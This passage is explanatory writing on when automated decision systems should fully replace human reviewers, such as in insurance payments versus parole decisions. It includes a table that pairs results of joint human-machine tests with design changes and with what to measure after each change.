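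There is therefore a good case for full automation when the machine does better on serious errors and in every group, when the right answers are known soon enough to reveal a decline in its performance, and when someone can reverse a wrong decision. Many insurance payments could meet these conditions. It would be hard for decisions about jail or parole to meet them, because the court often never learns what would have happened otherwise and can't give back the time someone served. If the machine is better on only some cases, giving it those and leaving the rest to the person captures most of the gain.

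The table matches results of a joint test to the change each one supports. Several rows may apply to the same deployer.

| Result of the joint test | Change it supports | What to measure after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers do better alone than with recommendations, and the machine is not better on any identifiable set of cases | Remove the machine | Whether reviewers return to their baseline |
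| Reviewers abandon many right first answers | Record their answers first and send disagreements to a second reviewer | Accuracy on the disputed cases, and effort on first answers |
| Harmful switches cluster where the machine is unsure | Show its confidence and allow more time, or withhold those recommendations | False negatives and false positives separately |
| Reviewers and the machine miss the same kind of case | Retune the machine towards errors that reviewers catch | Results on the real mixture of cases |
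| The machine is better when confident and reviewers are better on the rest | Divide the cases | Reviewers' accuracy on their share, and a random sample of the machine's |
| Reviewers' choices follow the order of a shortlist | Shuffle the list and hide the scores | How often reviewers choose options the machine left out |
| The machine alone does better than the pair on every costly error and in every group | Let the machine decide, if the law allows it | Random checks, appeals and results by group |
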